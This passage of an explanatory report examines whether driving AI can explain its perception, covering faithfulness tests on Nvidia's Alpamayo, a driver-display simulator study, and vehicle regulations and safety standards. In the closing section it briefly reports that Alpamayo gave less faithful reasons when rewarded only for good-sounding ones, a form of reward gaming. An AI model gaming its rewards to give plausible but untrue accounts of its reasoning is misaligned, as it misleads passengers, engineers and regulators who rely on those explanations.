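| Mild noise | 18% | 79% | 4% |
| Light fog | 17% | 77% | 4% |
| Brighter | 32% | 73% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 34% | 60% | 10% |
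| Severe noise | 53% | 63% | 27% |

The alarm works best when the image is only slightly degraded. In heavy fog, it misses 40% of the unsafe shifts. It also depends on a clean copy of the same image, which a car in fog does not have. The researchers suggest comparing reasons from one moment to the next instead, but have not tested this.

The test also doesn't show why the text and path change together. Alpamayo's words and the starting values for its path are partly random. The researchers used the same random seed each time, but if the new reason differs in length, the model may draw different random numbers when it plans the path. The path could then shift even if the meaning of the text had no effect. Running the model on clean images with different seeds would show how much of the shift is due to chance.

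In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the text off after one token. On clean images, the average distance from the human driver's path rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. This suggests that writing a reason helps, but the model had learned to plan after a complete sentence, so the interruption itself may have made the path worse. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they would need further controls, such as meaningless text of the same length.

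*Output Type Before Quality*, a follow-up by Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), reports less favourable results for the alarm. It examined 19,461 cases in which a degraded image had shifted the path substantially, and checked whether the action, object or cause named in the reason had changed. At least one had changed in only 48% of cases. In one of the remaining cases, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed when a change in brightness shifted its path by 32 metres on the combined measure, but the stated reason stayed the same.

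### Why a fluent reason can be wrong

Alpamayo's reports that the lane ahead was clear were no less confident when the image was degraded. In one case, it switched from keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead to reporting that nothing needed attention.

A language model learns which words usually follow others, as well as how words relate to images. When the image provides little evidence, the usual words tend to win. In simplified form,

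odds of "clear" = (usual odds of "clear") × (how strongly the image favours "clear").

If 95% of similar sentences in the training data describe the road as clear, the odds of "clear" are 19 to 1 before accounting for the image. When a stopped car is plainly visible, the image might favour "blocked" by 1,000 to 1, which makes the odds of "clear" 19 to 1,000, or about 2%. If fog hides most of the car and the image favours "blocked" by only 2 to 1, the odds of "clear" are 19 to 2, or about 90%. The sentence is equally fluent in both cases because the model learned its grammar from text.

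A reason of this kind can be faithful to the model's decision and still be wrong about the road. If the model never detected the stopped car, "the road is clear" may truly be why it kept driving. An engineer could learn from that explanation after the crash that the model had missed the car, but it would falsely reassure a passenger during the drive.

Checking the reason against the path would not catch this error, because both would be consistent with an empty road. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) notes the same limitation in a training reward that encourages a model's reason and path to agree, whether or not either matches the correct action. To catch the error, the car would need evidence from outside the model, such as a radar echo.

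### Showing the driver what the car has missed

A display can reveal a missed object if it marks everything the car has detected. A driver who sees a pedestrian with no box around them can infer that the car may not stop. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in a driving simulator with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, all of whom owned a car with driver assistance or were familiar with the technology.

The simulated car had a Level 2 system. A quarter of the drivers had no special display. For the others, the windscreen showed boxes around detected objects, a green line for the planned path, or both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night. Each driver encountered six silent failures, in which no alarm sounded for a hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. On the displays, the box was missing or the green line ran through the hazard.

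Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the published totals. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over, but the researchers found an indirect link. Drivers with displays rated their awareness of the situation higher, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. However, drivers gave these ratings after each event, so someone who had just noticed a hazard and taken over might report high awareness for that reason, regardless of the display.

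Boxes alone raised drivers' awareness ratings by 0.6 points compared with no display, on a scale where the average was 5.2. The planned path raised trust by 16 points when shown alone and by 21 points when shown with the boxes (the overall average was 46), even though the car was repeatedly failing to respond to hazards. Drivers who saw both rated their awareness lower than those who saw only boxes, perhaps because the extra graphics distracted them.

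Selvaraju and colleagues found in their experiment that heat maps also affected people's trust. But the evidence on driving is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen did improve drivers' responses to silent failures.

Their own experiment had only 12 drivers per display, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. It may also have made the task too easy, because the drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six in one drive, whereas a real driver may go months without one.

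The simulator also counted any takeover before the collision as a success, without checking whether the driver could still have avoided it. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before impact. At 30 mph, a car travels about 15 metres in that time and needs about 13 metres to stop if it immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 45 mph, it travels about 22 metres but needs about 29 to stop, so braking alone would not prevent the crash.

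### How early an explanation has to arrive

In Philadelphia, Ford's software first listed the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact. Even if it had immediately displayed a perfect explanation, a driver who needs two seconds to respond would have responded 1.6 seconds after the crash.

To stop in time, a driver with response time *r*, in a car travelling at speed *v* and braking at *a*, needs a warning at least

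*r* + *v* / 2*a*

seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed. A written reason takes longer to absorb than a tone or a symbol. At four words a second, ten words take another 2.5 seconds. The table assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed (mph) | Warning needed (s) | Warning needed if the driver first reads ten words (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 45 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
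| 72 | 4.3 | 6.8 |

Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead. At 72 mph, even a reason based on the far end of its path would come too late for a driver who had to read it first. The green line in the simulator showed the next three to five seconds, which is enough in a city. At 72 mph, though, a line covering less than 4.3 seconds would reach the obstacle too late for the driver.

Boxes on a display can warn the driver of a hazard the software has not detected, because the driver can see that the hazard has no box. But a missing box is a warning only once the car is close enough that a box should have appeared. If a display normally marked vehicles from 150 metres away, a car at 72 mph would reach the obstacle 4.7 seconds after coming within that range. The driver needs 4.3 of those seconds to respond and brake, which leaves less than half a second to notice that the box is missing.

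The driver also has to be looking at the road. Uber's operator in Tempe was not, and the Ford driver in Philadelphia probably was not either. An alarm might have alerted either of them, but a car cannot sound one for a hazard its software has not recognised.

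## What laws and safety standards require by way of explanation

An authority can take months to decide whether to allow a car on the road, so it has more time to use an explanation than a driver, who has only seconds. Even so, as of December 2026, no major vehicle rule in the European Union, Britain, the United States or China appears to require carmakers to make learned perception interpretable. The rules instead require companies to record what their cars do, test them and, increasingly, argue in writing that they are safe. Some technical standards recommend explanation, but they are voluntary.

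### The EU's AI law and its exception for cars

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a taxi company. The system's instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output.

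Under the EU AI Act, an AI safety component in a car can count as high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain vehicle laws from nearly all of the high-risk requirements, including the transparency duties in Article 13. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new rules under those laws, so vehicle law could later require transparency.

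Even Article 13 might not require an interpretable network, because a taxi company can use an output such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead" without knowing how the network produced it.

The main EU vehicle law for fully automated cars is *Commission Implementing Regulation* (EU) 2022/1426, which the Commission amended in March 2026. An authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU. According to the regulation's preamble, the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" in which the car will drive. The authority also reviews the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management and tests the car.

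So far the law has applied to few cars. According to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU legislation, registrations are limited to 1,500 per vehicle type a year, a limit the Commission proposed to lift first for automated valet parking. A separate rule, UN Regulation 171, covers Level 2 systems and applies if a manufacturer chooses to fit one.

### The UN rules and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The Forum adopted them as two instruments because countries belong to two different treaties.

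Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. It doesn't bind carmakers until a country writes it into its own law. Each country should start that process but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

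The other, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement that includes Britain, Japan and the EU. The United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than one-fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in December 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) forecast an earlier start, within about a month.

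Both instruments cover only Level 3 and above. They would not have applied to Autopilot, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or BlueCruise.

Under these rules, a manufacturer must submit a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes the safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

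Suppose a company claims that its car avoids stationary vehicles at night. It might argue that the car detects them far enough ahead, brakes hard enough and slows down when its sensors cannot see. As evidence, it might stage 300 night-time approaches to a parked car. If the car passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

But that figure applies only to scenes like the ones the company staged. If the network recognises parked cars by their tail lights and every test car had its lights on, the 300 tests provide little evidence about how it handles a car with its lights off. An explanation of the network's outputs could expose this gap in the argument. Tests with the lights off could also expose it, but only if someone thinks to run them.

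A manufacturer can therefore include explanations in its safety case, and Sidley notes that authorities may demand further demonstrations, audits or tests. But official summaries of the rules do not list interpretability as a requirement. NHTSA's summary covers driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after the car is on the road. The summary in *ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects UN vehicle documents, covers similar topics.

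This omission fits the forum's approach. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, calls the regulation technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A duty to use interpretable networks would restrict how companies design their software. Russia objected to such restrictions in 2021, arguing that the forum should set no design requirements for AI because AI is a design feature, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021).

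Other countries wanted closer scrutiny. In 2022 France raised concerns about transparency and said it was important to be able to check that AI systems work properly (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). In 2024 Britain pointed out that several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment, but that the UN has no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in road vehicles* (2024)).

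The forum adopted a document on AI in June 2024 that recommends companies validate and assess AI systems before deployment. Its drafters first called it a resolution but changed that to "guidance document" because the work was so immature, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The working group on automated driving has asked to draft amendments to both new instruments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries could use those amendments to propose a duty to explain.

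### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

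The Act provides for inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to reduce future risk and not to assign blame. They can compel people to hand over information, but if a company's engineers don't know why a network missed a pedestrian, the company has no explanation to give. Inspectors can still obtain the data and test the software, but their legal powers do not make the network interpretable. In 2025 the government planned to have the full Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

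In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve cars before sale. The new emergency-braking standard, for instance, tests whether a car brakes, not how its network recognises the obstacle. NHTSA also publishes voluntary guidance on automated driving, and in July 2026 it began a year-long consultation on an update that may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

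States control who may operate driverless cars on their roads. In California, a company that wants to deploy them must certify that it has tested them and considers them safe. Texas requires companies to state, among other things, that their cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the system fails. Neither state makes a company show why its network classifies objects as it does.

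In September 2025 China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, proposed to take effect in January 2027. The draft covers performance tests, driver monitoring and data recording. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told a UN working group in January 2026 that its national rule for automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

### What the technical standards recommend

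Engineers also work to standards, which describe good practice in more detail than laws do. Four are particularly relevant.

| Standard | What it covers | What it contains on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm caused by faults in electronics and software | No specific guidance on explaining neural networks |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm when nothing has broken | A recommendation to analyse interpretability |
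| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Explainability as a safety-related property, in an annex |
| UL 4600 (first published 2020) | Safety cases for vehicles that drive themselves | The company chooses its evidence and must justify it |

Under ISO 26262, engineers identify dangerous situations, assess the risk of each and take stricter precautions against the worst. For random faults, such as a failing chip, they must keep the probability of failure below a set limit. This approach does not fit the Tempe crash, in which Uber's system reported no faults and its software ran as written but still misjudged a pedestrian.

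ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour in a working system. Engineers search for conditions that trigger it, including conditions they have not yet thought of. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) note that the standard recommends interpretability analysis to show that a network bases its decisions on relevant data and not on artefacts, such as a feature of the test track. A company can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion.

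ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar thinking to AI and describes how a triggering condition can cause an error that spreads through the system. UL 4600, whose lead author was Koopman, requires a company to support each safety claim with argument and evidence but does not prescribe a technology.

None of these standards is legally binding by itself. A law, a contract or an approval authority can require a company to follow one, and a court may use it as a measure of good practice.

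### Which explanations could count as evidence

A company that follows these standards still has to decide what kind of explanation to provide. Priyadershi and colleagues examined this problem in the same study that tested Alpamayo's stated reasons. They derived 19 criteria from the three ISO documents and AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on arguing that machine learning is safe. The criteria cover seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents.

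ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of cause and effect that starts with a triggering condition. Priyadershi and colleagues based a criterion on this chain, requiring an explanation to contain a directed path from the condition to the dangerous behaviour. Even an accurate list of important features does not meet this criterion, because it does not show what leads to what.

They scored six types of method by the form of their output, without considering whether the content was correct.

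| Method | Output | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path from a cause to its effects | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Changed input that would alter the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Input features ranked by importance | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reason | Sentence produced by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
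| Grad-CAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare the methods at each stage, the researchers gave two points for a satisfied criterion and one for a partly satisfied criterion. They then calculated

gap = (best causal method's score − best other method's score) / maximum score.

Hazard identification has four criteria, for a maximum score of 8. The structural causal model scored 8 and the best of the other methods, the counterfactual, scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. The gap was 50% for both incident investigation and data management. The causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages.

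The distinction between cause and correlation matters for repairs. Suppose it rains in 10% of scenes, and a network misses 20% of cars in rain and 2% in dry weather. Drivers have their headlights on in 90% of rainy scenes and 10% of dry ones, but headlights do not affect whether the network detects a car. The network will still miss 11% of cars in scenes with headlights and only about 2% in scenes without them. A method that finds correlations might therefore rank headlights as important, even though switching them off would not prevent any misses.

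The scores depend heavily on how the researchers read the standards. They took requirements for cause-and-effect analysis to mean evidence of what would happen if someone changed the condition, but an engineer might accept a well-reasoned account instead. Priyadershi and colleagues, all four of whom work at Nvidia, acknowledge that they did the scoring themselves and that other readings would favour causal methods less.

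They also show that an explanation in the right form can still be wrong. They degraded recorded driving clips in seven ways and fitted a structural causal model to the results from an Nvidia driving model. Under the strictest statistical threshold, the causal model linked brighter images, darker images and random noise to shifts in the car's path, but missed fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. A simple comparison of clean and degraded clips showed that all seven had an effect.

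This comparison was a controlled experiment, because the researchers degraded the clips themselves and left everything else the same. It is therefore good evidence of cause, although the researchers class it as correlational. Investigators who can replay a crash can run the same kind of experiment without fitting a causal model.

Finding the cause of a single failure was harder. When the researchers tried to infer the type of degradation from its effects on the driving model, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common type. In 53% of the failures they examined where the stated reason had not changed, SHAP ranked the actual degradation among its top five features. That could help an engineer decide what to test next, but it would not prove a cause in a safety case.

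### What certification experts think

In early 2024 Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI and certification, in which an independent body checks that a product meets set requirements. The experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own networks. The study covers AI in general, not only cars.

All the experts considered transparency important. Several had used explanation tools to find errors in a network or to check during development whether its behaviour was plausible. But most did not expect such tools to assure that a system is safe. Almost all believed that explainability cannot be truly measured, or at least not without user studies. An inspector would therefore have no clear threshold for passing or failing a network.

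They disagreed about what this means for certification. Some thought that explanations would make little difference, either because performance thresholds matter more or because the methods will never be reliable enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used the tools successfully, argued that anything that finds defects early belongs in certification, as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a certain property).

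Two experts raised the more basic problem that certifiers generally assume a manufacturer's evidence is correct and check only whether it meets the requirements. An explanation may be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest, and a dishonest manufacturer can produce almost any explanation it likes. Certifiers would therefore need the expertise to check how a manufacturer had produced its explanations.

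Another expert pointed out that ordinary safety testing assumes one test case can stand for many similar ones. This assumption is hard to justify for a neural network because two scenes that look alike to a person may produce different outputs. This weakens the case for relying on tests alone, but an explanation helps only if it correctly identifies which scenes the network treats alike.

Fresz and colleagues think more interviews would not have changed their main findings, which is a strong claim to base on 15 people from their own networks. The specific problems the interviews reveal are more useful than the counts of how many experts held each view.

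### Should the law require explanations?

Supporters of a legal duty can argue that companies will not do enough voluntarily. Experts in Fresz and colleagues' study said that most projects do not build explanation into standard development, partly because clients see too little value in it to pay for it. In two surveys of research on explainable driving, Priyadershi and colleagues found no structural causal models or causal tracing at any stage of development. A duty would give companies a reason to develop better methods.

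The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, favours designing systems to be explainable from the start. Its *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), based on a 2023 meeting of experts, argues that such systems would help investigators find the causes of crashes, so that known risks do not return. Participants also noted that making a model explainable does not have to make it less accurate. If they are right, the law could require companies to make their networks explainable without necessarily making them perform worse.

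The public also has an interest in knowing why someone was hurt. Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, gives the example of Molly, a girl hit by a car while crossing the road alone. Her family would want to know when the car detected her, what it classified her as and whether it braked. A good event log can show all of this, but not why the network misclassified her, and a company that has never had to explain its network may be unable to say.

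The main argument against a duty to explain is that nobody can yet reliably check compliance. ITF itself warns that highlighting the influential parts of an image is not enough. In its example, the heat maps for two entirely different labels highlight nearly the same part of a photograph, and both might satisfy a law that required only "an explanation".

Such a law could also give false reassurance. Suppose 20% of the networks that companies submit have a serious flaw, and an explanation check passes 95% of sound networks but also 70% of flawed ones. About 16% of the networks that pass would still be flawed. If a driving test passes the same share of sound networks but only 10% of flawed ones, under 3% of the networks that pass would be flawed. The explanation check helps a little, but the public could find its certificate just as convincing as the driving test's.

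A badly designed duty to explain might even make explanations less faithful. This happened with Alpamayo when Nvidia rewarded it only for giving good reasons. Companies that had to satisfy an inspector might likewise train their models to give acceptable explanations, whether or not these were true.

Another objection is that a company would have to produce and check new explanations after each major software update, using engineers who could otherwise be running tests or fixing known faults. Krid (2021), in slides for the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the "Black Box approach" critical for safety. She recommends approving cars through road tests, simulations and audits, which examine a car's behaviour without requiring anyone to understand its network.

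One of Fresz and colleagues' experts objected that the law would demand more of AI than of people, who often justify their actions afterwards without knowing their real motives. But a fault in a network affects every car that runs it, which is a good reason to demand more of the network, though not necessarily an explanation.

The trade-secret objection is easier to answer. ITF accepts that explainable systems could expose valuable intellectual property, but suggests that an independent regulator or another third party could investigate and release only the information needed for safety, so competitors would not see the network.

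On current evidence, a general duty to make perception interpretable would be premature, because a regulator could not tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one. It would be easier to enforce a narrower duty that applies after a serious crash. The law could require the company to preserve the software and sensor data, and to let investigators supervise a replay and check it against the car's log. The company would not have to claim that it fully understands its network.
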